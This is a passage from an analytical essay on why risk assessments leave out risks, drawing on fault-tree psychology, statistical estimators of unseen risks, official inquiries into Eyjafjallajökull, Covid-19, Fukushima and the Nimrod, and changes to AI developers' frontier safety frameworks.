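The result may have explanations other than forgetting. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested forgetting (availability) against two alternatives, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity means that people may file an unlisted cause under a named branch. For example, if the tree has no branch for the starting system, someone could reasonably put a corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor under "battery" without having overlooked it. Credibility means that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. To separate these explanations, they varied the credibility of the cover story and, in a separate task, had people generate causes of the fault.

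Credibility is particularly relevant to risk assessments. A student has some reason to suspect that a psychologist's diagram is a trick, but an official who receives a list from a government department or a leading AI company often has good reason to trust it, since the people who made it probably know more than the official does. That trust becomes a problem if the people who made the list expected readers to point out the gaps.

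Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that the number of categories also influences people's probability estimates. They suggest that people start by giving every category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The starting probability is 25% with four categories and about 14% with seven. The bias appeared in five studies and was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Availability, ambiguity and a wish to please the researcher could not fully account for it.

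Equal starting shares cannot fully explain the car experiments either. If students had started from equal shares, those whose tree had four branches would have put "other" at 25%. They ended at 14%, further from the 46.8% implied by the full tree, so something else must have lowered their estimates.

The bias still gives whoever designs a form some influence over the answers. Suppose a company's risk form has six rows for different kinds of cyberattack and one for misaligned AI. People who fill it in will tend to give cyberattacks a larger total than they would if cyberattacks also had only one row, even if the evidence is the same. The 1978 study found a similar effect with the car, where people judged a branch more important when the researchers split it in two.

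*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers a simpler account, that people reason correctly but make random errors when they recall past cases. Suppose someone misremembers one case in ten, in either direction. An event that happened in 10% of cases will then seem to have happened in 18% of them (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%). If four such events have a true total of 40%, the person's separate estimates will add up to 72%, but their estimate for the four together will be 42%. Random error can therefore explain why the estimates in a detailed list add up to too much. It explains the students' neglect of "other" less well, because random errors pull estimates towards one half and would hardly have moved a share of 46.8%.

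These explanations suggest different remedies. If the trouble is availability, asking assessors to name some unlisted risks before they judge how complete a list is could help, but it can also backfire. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who came up with more causes of the fault gave "all other problems" a smaller share than those who came up with fewer. The people with longer lists found the task difficult and seem to have taken this as a sign that little was left to find. In later experiments, the ease of recalling causes influenced people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. A request for "ten risks that we missed" is therefore safer with specialists than with a general audience.

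An assessor also cannot rely on a wide margin of error to cover items missing from the list. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the right answer, the answer falls outside that range 20% to 50% of the time. In a 1976 study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of being right, but none of the seven ranges contained the actual height.

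### When separate teams look at the same system

A team can't easily see what it has missed, but a second team working separately can reveal some of it. In 2009 Shebl, Franklin and Barber reported on two groups of staff, from two hospitals in the same NHS trust, who used the same method to list what could go wrong when patients receive the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Only 17% of the failures they identified were on both lists.

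At a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs, Potts and colleagues (2014) compared a structured "what if" discussion with a step-by-step analysis of how each stage of care could fail. The two workshops took place one after the other on the same day. The discussion produced 61 risks and the step-by-step analysis 72, and each method missed more than half of what the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the risks that the clinic already knew about from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents. Potts and colleagues concluded that neither method could be comprehensive by itself, and that the way the workshops defined the problem had strongly affected the results.

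Molich and colleagues (2004) compared more teams, though on software, where faults are mostly less dangerous. Nine organisations tested how easy the Hotmail website was to use and reported 310 different problems. Of these, 232 (75%) each appeared in only one organisation's report, and only two appeared in six or more reports.

The nine teams may have disagreed for reasons other than carelessness. Some of the 232 problems may have been trivial or mistaken, and two teams may have described the same problem so differently that nobody matched the descriptions. But Molich and colleagues classed some problems found by only one team as serious or critical, so noise in the reports cannot explain all of the disagreement.

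### Estimating the chance of something new

Repetition in a set of incident reports gives some information about what is missing. If nearly every new report describes a familiar type of incident, few common types can be left to discover, but if many types have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. I. J. Good published an estimator based on this idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

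Suppose an organisation has 200 incident reports, and 30 of them are each the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%. To see why, imagine removing one report at random. Its type is absent from the other 199 only if it is one of the 30. If the next report comes from the same source, its chance of being of a new type should be about the same.

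This estimate has a 95% range of roughly 7% to 23% if another 20 types appear exactly twice, according to a formula Warren Esty published in 1983.

The 15% is a share of future reports, so it does not give the number of missing types. Each missing type must be rare, because a type that made up 15% of all incidents would almost certainly have appeared among 200 reports. Anne Chao's estimator (1984) gives a lower bound on the number of missing types: the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number of types seen twice. Here that is 30² / (2 × 20), or about 22. There could be many more if most are extremely rare.

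Neither estimator accounts for severity, so the result is the same whether the unseen types are paperwork errors or explosions. An organisation with a Good–Turing estimate of 1% could still be missing a type of incident that would destroy it. Incident reports can't include an event that has never happened anywhere, so to find such risks the organisation has to use lists of things people think could happen.

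### Estimating what two teams missed

Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later seeing how many of a second catch have marks. This is called capture–recapture, and it also works on lists. Suppose one team finds 40 risks and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30 risks, or two thirds. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the risks, the first team found two thirds of those too. Its 40 risks are then two thirds of the total, which gives

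40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two teams together found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different risks, so about ten are missing. With numbers this small, the standard error is about five, so the true total could plausibly be 70, or the teams could have found every risk.

For the blood-thinning clinic, the same calculation gives a larger gap. The methods shared at most 30 risks, since each missed more than half of the risks the other found. If they shared 30, the estimated total is 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146, of which the workshops found 103. If they shared fewer, the estimated gap is wider.

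The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The set of risks stays the same while both teams work.
- Each team's chance of finding a risk does not depend on whether the other team found it.
- At least one team is equally likely to find any of the risks.
- Someone can tell reliably when two entries describe the same risk.

If the teams overlap for any reason other than chance, the estimate will be too low, because the number of risks they share is the divisor. In the example with 40 and 30 risks, suppose the teams share 20 because both read the same well-known report, and would have shared only 10 if they had worked from different material. With 10 in common, the estimate would have been 120 instead of 60.

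This can happen even if the teams haven't read the same report and don't know about each other. Suppose there are 100 risks, of which 50 are easy to think of and 50 are difficult. Each team has a 70% chance of finding each easy risk and a 10% chance of finding each difficult one. On average, each team will find 40 risks (35 easy and five difficult), with about 25 in common. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 25 = 64. The teams have found 55 different risks, so they would conclude that nine are missing, when the real number is 45. Almost all of the missing risks are difficult ones, which may well be where the organisation most needs help.

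Software engineers have tried the method on inspections, in which several people read the same document or program to find its defects. Briand and colleagues (2000) found that with too few inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough, and that it could substantially underestimate the number of defects. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Chao also developed a lower bound for this situation. For the nine tests of Hotmail, this bound suggests at least 300 undiscovered problems, about as many as the organisations had found. False alarms among the 232 unique reports would inflate the figure.

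### Why AI risk lists break the assumptions

People who write AI risk lists read one another's work. The MIT repository's categories, for example, began as a revision of DeepMind's. Two companies that consult such lists will agree more than if each had started from nothing, and this agreement lowers the capture–recapture estimate of how many risks are missing. The problem is worse if both ask the same language model for ideas, because both will then tend to miss the risks the model usually omits.

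Copying also distorts the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose the 200 items in the earlier example are entries from published risk lists, and a new author copies 15 of the 30 that had appeared only once. There are now 215 entries, and 15 types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next entry will be new falls from 15% to 7%, even though the copying added no information about AI.

Both methods also assume that the technology will stay much as it was when people collected the data. A Good–Turing estimate from UK companies' 2020 annual reports, which barely mentioned deepfakes, could not have allowed for better image generators. If two capture–recapture teams work a year apart and new risks appear in between, the formula estimates the total at the later date, which is too high for the earlier one. If some old risks also disappear, perhaps because developers fixed the weakness behind them,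 the estimate is too high for both dates.

The most basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one risk. The same event can appear under different names in two taxonomies, as with the agent that scheduled a factory's maintenance badly. In the example with 40 and 30 risks, a generous reviewer might match 25 pairs, for an estimated total of 48, while a strict one might match only 12, for a total of 100.

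For the MIT repository, the Good–Turing estimate depends on what counts as a type. If each subdomain is a type, none has only one entry, so the estimated chance that the next entry would need a new subdomain is zero. If each of the 1,612 entries in the spring 2025 version is its own type, the estimated chance that the next entry would be a new type is 100%. Neither figure is useful. The entries that the team left outside every domain are better evidence about missing categories than the estimate of zero, because someone can at least read them.

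Careful design can reduce some of these problems. An organisation could give two teams the same definition of a risk, have them work in the same month from different sources, and ask a third group to match the results without knowing which team wrote which entry. The same risks would still be easy for both teams to spot, so the estimate would probably still be too low. A small estimated gap may only mean that the teams think alike, so a large one deserves more trust, as long as the matching was sound. If two well-separated teams share almost no entries, their lists are clearly incomplete.

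### Hypotheses nobody has formulated

All of these estimates use patterns in what people have already found. Philosophers of science have asked more generally how anyone can give a probability to a hypothesis that nobody has formulated. Abner Shimony discussed this question in 1970 in terms of the "catch-all" hypothesis, which says that none of the hypotheses under consideration is true.

The catch-all makes it hard to apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose investigators at a hospital are studying a series of wrong drug doses. They give a 50% probability to prescribing errors, 40% to faulty pumps and 10% to something else. They then learn that three wards had the same wrong dose on the same night. To apply the rule, they have to estimate how likely this would be under each hypothesis. They might say 1% for prescribing errors and 2% for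 faulty pumps. They have no basis for an estimate under "something else", because the likelihood depends on what the other cause is.

The choice greatly affects the result. If the investigators say 1%, the probability of "something else" falls from 10% to about 7%. If they say 50%, perhaps because they vaguely suspect a hidden connection between the wards, the probability rises to about 79%.

Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that scientists can avoid the problem by comparing only the hypotheses they have. The evidence makes faulty pumps 1.6 times as likely as prescribing errors, whatever the investigators think about the catch-all. This comparison works for choosing between two theories, but it doesn't help the hospital decide whether to keep looking for a third. Checking whether a risk assessment is complete likewise requires a judgment about the catch-all.

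Economists have asked how people should revise their beliefs after they discover a new possibility. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, a person who becomes aware of a new possibility lowers the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so their relative likelihoods stay the same. If the hospital had put faulty pumps at 60% and prescribing errors at 40%, and then gave 10% to a newly discovered cause, the old ones would fall to 54% and 36%, still a ratio of three to two.

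Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected in 2021 that discovering a new possibility can change the relative likelihood of the old ones. Suppose the newly discovered cause is a corrupted software update, and the investigators had not known that the pumps ran software. They might now reasonably think that ordinary pump faults are more likely, relative to prescribing errors, than they had assumed. A defender of the rule can reply that the investigators have learned both a new possibility and a new fact about pumps, and that the rule applies only to the possibility. That seems a fair defence, although in a real investigation people usually learn both at once.

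Even where the rule works, it gives the hospital no reason to assign the new cause 10% rather than 1% or 40%, and it applies only after the discovery. In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who know that they may be unaware of something. Such a person can have a degree of belief that a surprise will occur, and use it in decisions, without being able to describe the surprise. The theory shows that this is coherent, but it does not supply the degree of belief.

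The most defensible source for an estimate is probably a track record. If an organisation has made 20 annual assessments, and six of them were followed within five years by a serious event that was not on the list, it has grounds to put the chance of such an event in the five years after its next assessment at around 30%. Like Good–Turing, this estimate may fail if the future does not resemble the past. Twenty assessments is also a small sample, especially when one event can count against several of them. But the organisation can make the estimate without describing the missing risk. The estimate also gives it a reason to pay for precautions that do not depend on knowing the cause, such as spare capacity, safety margins and the ability to stop a system quickly.

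## Left-out risks that later mattered in other fields

Official inquiries are a good source on missed risks because investigators can demand internal papers and question the people who wrote them. The four cases below involve volcanic ash, a pandemic, a nuclear plant and a military aircraft. In each case, somebody had identified the danger before it did any harm.

### Volcanic ash and the UK's national assessment

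Since 2005 the British government has carried out a classified assessment of emergencies that could strike the country within five years. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010), the public version, describes how officials identify risks by consulting experts across government, estimate how likely and damaging each one is, and then compare them.

Earth scientists had warned the government about Icelandic ash for years, according to the Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010). Airlines also knew that ash could stop a jet engine. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet failed in an ash cloud near Java, and the crew restarted them. Sue Loughlin, head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, told MPs that the 2010 eruption had not particularly surprised volcanologists, as Parallel Parliament's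 *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011) records.

In 2009, officials removed the risk of natural hazards disrupting aviation from the assessment. MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked why and reported that "No explanation was provided" (quoted in Smulian, *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'*, 2011). Andrew Miller, who chaired the committee, said in a debate that he couldn't find anyone who admitted responsibility (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011*, 2011).

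The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*, by a panel that first met after the eruption, lists four criteria for including a risk. The risk had to meet the legal definition of an emergency, be likely enough, do enough damage, and either add something new to planning or be serious enough to need a decision about specific plans. If officials used similar criteria in 2009, ash could have failed several of them. For example, closed airports kill few people directly, and planners already prepared for other kinds of transport disruption. But without a record of why officials left ash out, nobody could check whether their reason was still sound.

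In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted, and British airspace stayed closed for most of a week. The only guidance told pilots to avoid ash, so regulators and engine makers had to work out during the crisis how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through. The disruption cost the UK economy hundreds of millions of pounds, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011). The committee thought the government would "undoubtedly" have coped better if it had listened to scientists. That is likely but less certain than the committee suggests, because manufacturers and foreign regulators had to agree on a safe limit for ash, and listing the risk in a British assessment would not by itself have produced one.

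The government then gave its chief scientific adviser a formal role in the assessment, and a minister told MPs that an independent scientific group would advise on the 2012 edition, according to Parallel Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2013) says that officials consult experts in government departments "and beyond". It lists both an ash cloud like that of 2010 and a long, gas-rich eruption like that of Laki in 1783–84, with the second among the four highest-priority risks. That entry drew on modelling by University of Leeds researchers, who found that such an eruption could cause well over 100,000 deaths across Europe, according to the university's *UK Government instigates contingency planning based on evidence of potential fatalities*. According to the Cabinet Office's more recent *Volcanic eruption* entry, planners should prepare for up to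 15 days of severe disruption to flights.

### A pandemic of the wrong kind

The same national assessment did include pandemics. For each risk, officials chose a "reasonable worst case", a severe but believable version of the event, and planners prepared for that. Influenza and new infectious diseases had separate scenarios. In the 2010 register, the Cabinet Office said pandemic influenza could infect up to half the population and cause between 50,000 and 750,000 extra deaths. It thought a new disease like SARS, a coronavirus disease that had killed over 750 people worldwide, was unlikely to spread to the UK. If one did, and the authorities were slow to act, it expected an outbreak on the scale of Toronto's, which had 251 cases.

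Officials therefore knew about coronaviruses. The Cabinet Office warned that a new infection could spread rapidly before anyone detected it. In February 2016, health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in Exercise Alice.

The planners' categories left out a new virus that spread as widely as influenza. They treated any disease that infected millions as influenza, and a new virus as something hospitals could contain. This mattered because plans for influenza relied partly on drugs that don't work against coronaviruses. By 2010 the government had enough of one such drug, the antiviral Tamiflu, to treat up to 80% of the population.

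Officials also limited the severity of the influenza scenario for practical reasons. They assumed that 2% of infected people would die, as in the 1918 pandemic, although bird flu had killed a far higher share of the people known to have caught it. Miller said his committee had heard that the NHS could not plan for anything worse. The committee objected that the worst case depended on how much the government was prepared to spend rather than on the best evidence.

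Covid-19 reached the UK in January 2020, and by the end of 2023 more than 235,000 people had died with the disease recorded on their death certificates. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was for influenza, and ministers virtually abandoned it once the pandemic began. NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health trusts, lists five flaws the Inquiry found in how the government assessed risk. They include too much reliance on the influenza scenario and a focus on coping with a disease instead of preventing its spread.

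Influenza was a reasonable first priority because it had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century and another in 2009, whereas no coronavirus was known to have caused one. Some of the preparation proved useful, since officials based much of the emergency Coronavirus Act on a draft law for an influenza pandemic. But planners used one scenario to represent all large pandemics, so they had no reason to ask which of their measures would fail against a different virus.

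In the 2023 register, the government changed its pandemic scenario to an unknown respiratory disease, which is broader but still a single scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants assessors to consider a wider range, according to its *Inquiry Recommendations* page. The UK Government says it has made significant changes to its crisis response structures since then, and it published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. That autumn, it rehearsed for an imaginary enterovirus pandemic in Exercise Pegasus.

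### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, estimated tsunami heights with a method the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. Engineers modelled the largest known earthquakes along each stretch of the offshore fault. They had no record of a large tsunami-producing earthquake directly off Fukushima, so they didn't include one there. The method gave a maximum wave of 5.7 metres, which TEPCO raised to 6.1 metres in 2009. The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

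In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research body had reached a different view. It thought an earthquake of about magnitude 8, of a type that causes unusually large tsunamis, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, and it put the chance of one somewhere along the trench at about 20% in 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima, using the dimensions of one that had struck further north in 1896. The model produced a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant.

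That July Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the engineering society to study the question further. The decision had a defensible basis, since the engineers had based their estimate on an earthquake from elsewhere and experts disagreed about whether one like it could happen off Fukushima. But TEPCO would not act on the higher figure without the society's approval, and meanwhile it kept using its existing, lower estimate without any new evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident criticises TEPCO for taking no interim measures, and the regulator for not requiring prompt action. TEPCO could have made important rooms watertight or put spare generators on higher ground without waiting for the study, and at much less cost than a sea wall.

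TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. The study was still unfinished four days later, when a magnitude 9 earthquake sent waves of about 14 to 15 metres into the site. The water flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The parliamentary commission that investigated the Fukushima nuclear accident called it "manmade". It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity (National Diet of Japan, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012).

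The British *Blackett Review*, which was still under way when the tsunami struck, said the tsunami's height "might have been regarded as inconceivable" beforehand. In fact, TEPCO had calculated almost that height three years earlier, though for a different earthquake. The review sensibly concluded that engineers should design for what they don't know, but it mistook a risk TEPCO had considered and excluded for one the company had overlooked. Outsiders can easily make this mistake when a company keeps its calculations private.

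Acting on the estimate might not have prevented the disaster. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the real tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented. The court's reasoning applies less to watertight rooms, which would have helped whatever direction the water came from.

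Japan created a new nuclear regulator in September 2012. Since 2013, operators have had to protect both existing and new plants against the largest tsunami that current evidence suggests.

### Open hazards on the Nimrod

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Between 2001 and 2005 the Ministry of Defence had one prepared for the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. Its engineers listed hazards in a log, and each hazard was to stay "Open" until someone had shown it was under control.

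The engineers recorded the hazard that later mattered as H73. In one compartment, leaking fuel could reach a duct that carried very hot air. A warning also came from outside the safety case in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

*The Nimrod Review*, barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the government, found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped (H73 was in both), so the percentages can't be added. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had recommended only further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the Ministry's project team the impression that the job was complete and did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not stop them.

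The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought most people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork.

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most probably started when escaped fuel touched a hot duct. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

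The RAF stopped refuelling Nimrods in flight after another fuel leak in 2007, and the Ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate air safety. Haddon-Cave also recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", because the old name encouraged people to start from the conclusion.

### Different causes, different remedies

Only one of the four is an exclusion in the plain sense that assessors considered a risk and took it off the list.

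| Case | What assessors set aside | Main cause | Was it an exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic ash | Disruption of flights by natural hazards | Screening, with no stated reason | Yes |
| Covid-19 | A large pandemic from a new virus | Choice of category | No, new diseases were listed but underrated |
| Fukushima | The 15.7-metre estimate | Standard of evidence | In part: TEPCO assessed tsunamis but left out the higher figure |
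| Nimrod | Fire from fuel on a hot duct | A status label that nobody followed up | No, the hazard was listed, left unfinished and then underrated |

A list of dropped risks, with reasons, would have helped most with volcanic ash, because a reviewer could have shown the reason to a volcanologist. It would have done little for the Nimrod, because hazard H73 was never dropped. H73 needed a named person with a deadline, and a rule that nobody could sign off the safety case until that person had finished. Pandemic planners needed to ask how bad the worst new disease could be before categorizing it. TEPCO needed a rule about which estimate to use while experts still disagreed.

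The labels "open" and "under study" had a similar effect in practice. Both describe work in progress, so nobody has to defend ignoring the danger. TEPCO's managers could truthfully say that they had not rejected the higher estimate, but without a deadline, the plant was no better protected than if they had rejected it.

Motives and procedures both help explain why these risks were left out. Sea walls are expensive, the Ministry of Defence was short of money, and money clearly affected the influenza scenario too. The Japanese commission blamed a regulator that had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. A sceptic could conclude that procedure is the wrong explanation, because people with a reason not to see a problem will find a way round any form. But an executive who wants to postpone spending can do so more easily if the rules allow an open-ended study than if they require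 temporary protection until the study is complete. The sceptic's argument is weakest for volcanic ash, because leaving it on the list would have cost very little.

### Judging with the outcome known

The investigators in all four inquiries were at a disadvantage because they already knew what had happened. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known war in nineteenth-century India and asking how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had been told that one outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know.

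Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect on a decision much like those in the inquiries. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Others read similar evidence, learned that a flood had happened, and were asked whether the city had been negligent not to pay. Of these, 57% said it had.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues had 112 anaesthetists judge the care in real cases where a patient had come to harm. They made two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when a temporary injury became permanent. (Strictly speaking, this is outcome bias, which concerns the quality of a decision, but an inquiry is exposed to both.)

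Courts can disagree about what people should have foreseen. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, largely because it thought the 2002 earthquake forecast was reliable enough to act on. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision, concluding that the executives could not have been expected to foresee the tsunami.

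The 2009 swine flu pandemic shows the opposite problem. The government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, but just over 450 people died, and many concluded that ministers had exaggerated. Eleven years later the government faced criticism for preparing too little. Neither outcome alone can show whether a worst case was reasonable, because a worst case is not a forecast.

The Department for Transport's *Volcanic eruptions* (2025) puts the chance of an ash plume reaching northern Europe at 20% per decade, or roughly 11% over the assessment's five-year period (1 − √0.8). If officials had known this figure in 2009, they would still have been right to think an ash cloud unlikely within those five years. But if the figure was similar then, they were wrong to drop a disruptive event with a one-in-nine chance, whether or not the volcano erupted.

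Hindsight bias can't account for everything the inquiries found. TEPCO calculated the 15.7-metre wave in 2008, and BAE Systems recorded H73 as open years before the fire. The dates of these documents don't depend on anyone's memory. The bias affects how an investigator judges the weight a document deserved at the time. An investigator reads the TEPCO calculation as one of a few dozen papers about tsunamis, while Muto had to weigh it alongside all the other concerns of a nuclear division.

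### The exclusions that nobody investigates

The larger problem with these cases is how they were selected. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries find risks that people wrongly set aside much more often than risks they rightly set aside.

The 2013 register gives some idea of how many cases never get examined. The Cabinet Office included about 80 types of event in the full assessment and kept another 40 or so on a reserve list, because they did not meet the definition of an emergency but might in future. It also named three risks it had considered and excluded as too unlikely or not damaging enough: a significant asteroid strike on a populated area of the UK, a significant earthquake in the UK, and a plant disease with serious consequences for human welfare. Officials reconsidered such exclusions every year.

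Some excluded events will happen even if assessors are good at their job. Suppose assessors exclude 40 independent risks, each with a 2% chance of occurring in the next five years. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, so a single occurrence is no evidence against the assessors. Four or more would be, because that would happen less than 1% of the time if the 2% figure were right. Even a thorough inquiry into one event can't distinguish these situations.

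Inquiries also tend to miss risks that one person raised and another acted on. Tokai No. 2, another nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, is a fairly rare documented example. After the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, the operator built a wall about 6.1 metres high around the pumps that cooled its emergency generators, where the older wall had been about 4.9 metres. The tsunami of March 2011 reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through a section that workers had not finished sealing and disabled one pump, but the others kept running and the plant shut down safely. Tokai is much less well known than Fukushima, but it is just as informative about what happens when an operator takes a new estimate seriously.

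A fair test of how well assessors exclude risks would start with a complete list of the risks they kept and dropped on a given date, before anyone knew the results. The testers would define in advance which events count as having mattered. They would then follow every risk for a fixed period and count four groups: risks kept that occurred, risks kept that didn't, risks dropped that occurred, and risks dropped that didn't. Inquiries mostly supply examples of dropped risks that occurred, and the number of dropped risks that didn't occur is almost always missing. To reduce hindsight bias, a separate group could judge the original reasons for each exclusion without knowing what happened next.

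A kept risk that never occurs isn't necessarily a false alarm, since preparation may have prevented it. For rare catastrophes, five years is much too short to tell a good exclusion from a lucky one, so some of the evidence would have to come from near misses, which the *Blackett Review* also recommended studying. The test would have to include costs too, because a government that never dropped a risk would make no wrongful exclusions but would spread its money across hundreds of plans. The Tamiflu stockpile shows that even a well-founded precaution can be expensive and go largely unused.

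Outsiders can't run this test on the UK's assessment, because the full assessment is classified and the public register names only a few of the excluded risks. The Cabinet Office could, since it has a 2013 reserve list of about 40 entries and the five years the assessment covered ended in 2018.

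## Left-out risks that later mattered in AI

Most of the evidence about AI comes from developers, because few outsiders have had the power to demand internal papers, as an inquiry can. But developers do publish dated versions of their policies, which often show what a company had written about a risk before it mattered. The examples below cover four risks that people had identified in advance: persuasion, hacking, sycophancy (a chatbot flattering its users and agreeing with them too readily), and sexual images of people who did not consent to them.

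Persuasion and hacking moved on and off the companies' lists between 2023 and 2026.

| Date | Document | Persuasion or manipulation | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first *Preparedness Framework* | Four levels | Four levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Removed | Two thresholds |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | Left out, in a footnote | Under investigation, no threshold |
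| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Critical level added | Critical level |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, policy version 3.1 | No row | No row |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Listed, no tiers | Three tiers |

### Persuasion

In the trial version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories. It was concerned that a model could remove almost all the human effort that strong persuasion normally takes. At the "low" level, a model's writing would be about as convincing as a low-quality article, and at "medium" it would match ordinary human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A "high" model would have the effect of a "country-wide change agent", and a "critical" one could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still above medium after safeguards.

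In August 2024, OpenAI used this scale to rate GPT-4o, then its main model, as borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. In OpenAI's tests on political topics, the model's articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category, citing its new definition of severe harm. It also said that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It listed its own policies, its work on a technical standard for recording where images and videos come from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. This exclusion was better documented than the British decision to drop volcanic ash, because it had a date, a reason and a list of other processes that would take over. But OpenAI did not say what finding or event would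 make it reconsider.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to OpenAI's decision to give persuasion lower priority as a risk. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a possible pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approach it.

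An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought the decision was reasonable. He said that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than helping someone make a weapon. As an example of this ambiguity, Goldman and Kahn cite researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A test that only measured how much a model changes people's minds would count this effect as a danger.

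The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The harms Radsch described fall on individuals, so OpenAI's definition of severe harm could exclude them even if everyone agreed they were real. She is objecting to the framework's purpose. The argument about testing is more factual, and later research has weakened it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk about politics with one of 19 language models, and measured how much their views changed. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. The results can't be used to predict how many votes a real campaign would change, but they show that a developer could compare the persuasiveness of two models before releasing either.

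Other companies reached different conclusions. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but thought the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. In September 2025, Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm (Flynn et al.). It based the threshold on its own research into how AI manipulates people.

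Persuasion reappeared in OpenAI's documents in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", the only risk in the *Frontier Governance Framework* without tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area", which is odd because the company had published a four-level scale for persuasion in 2023. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to reuse it, since a test for a "country-wide change agent" would be hard to design, but the new document does not mention the old scale.

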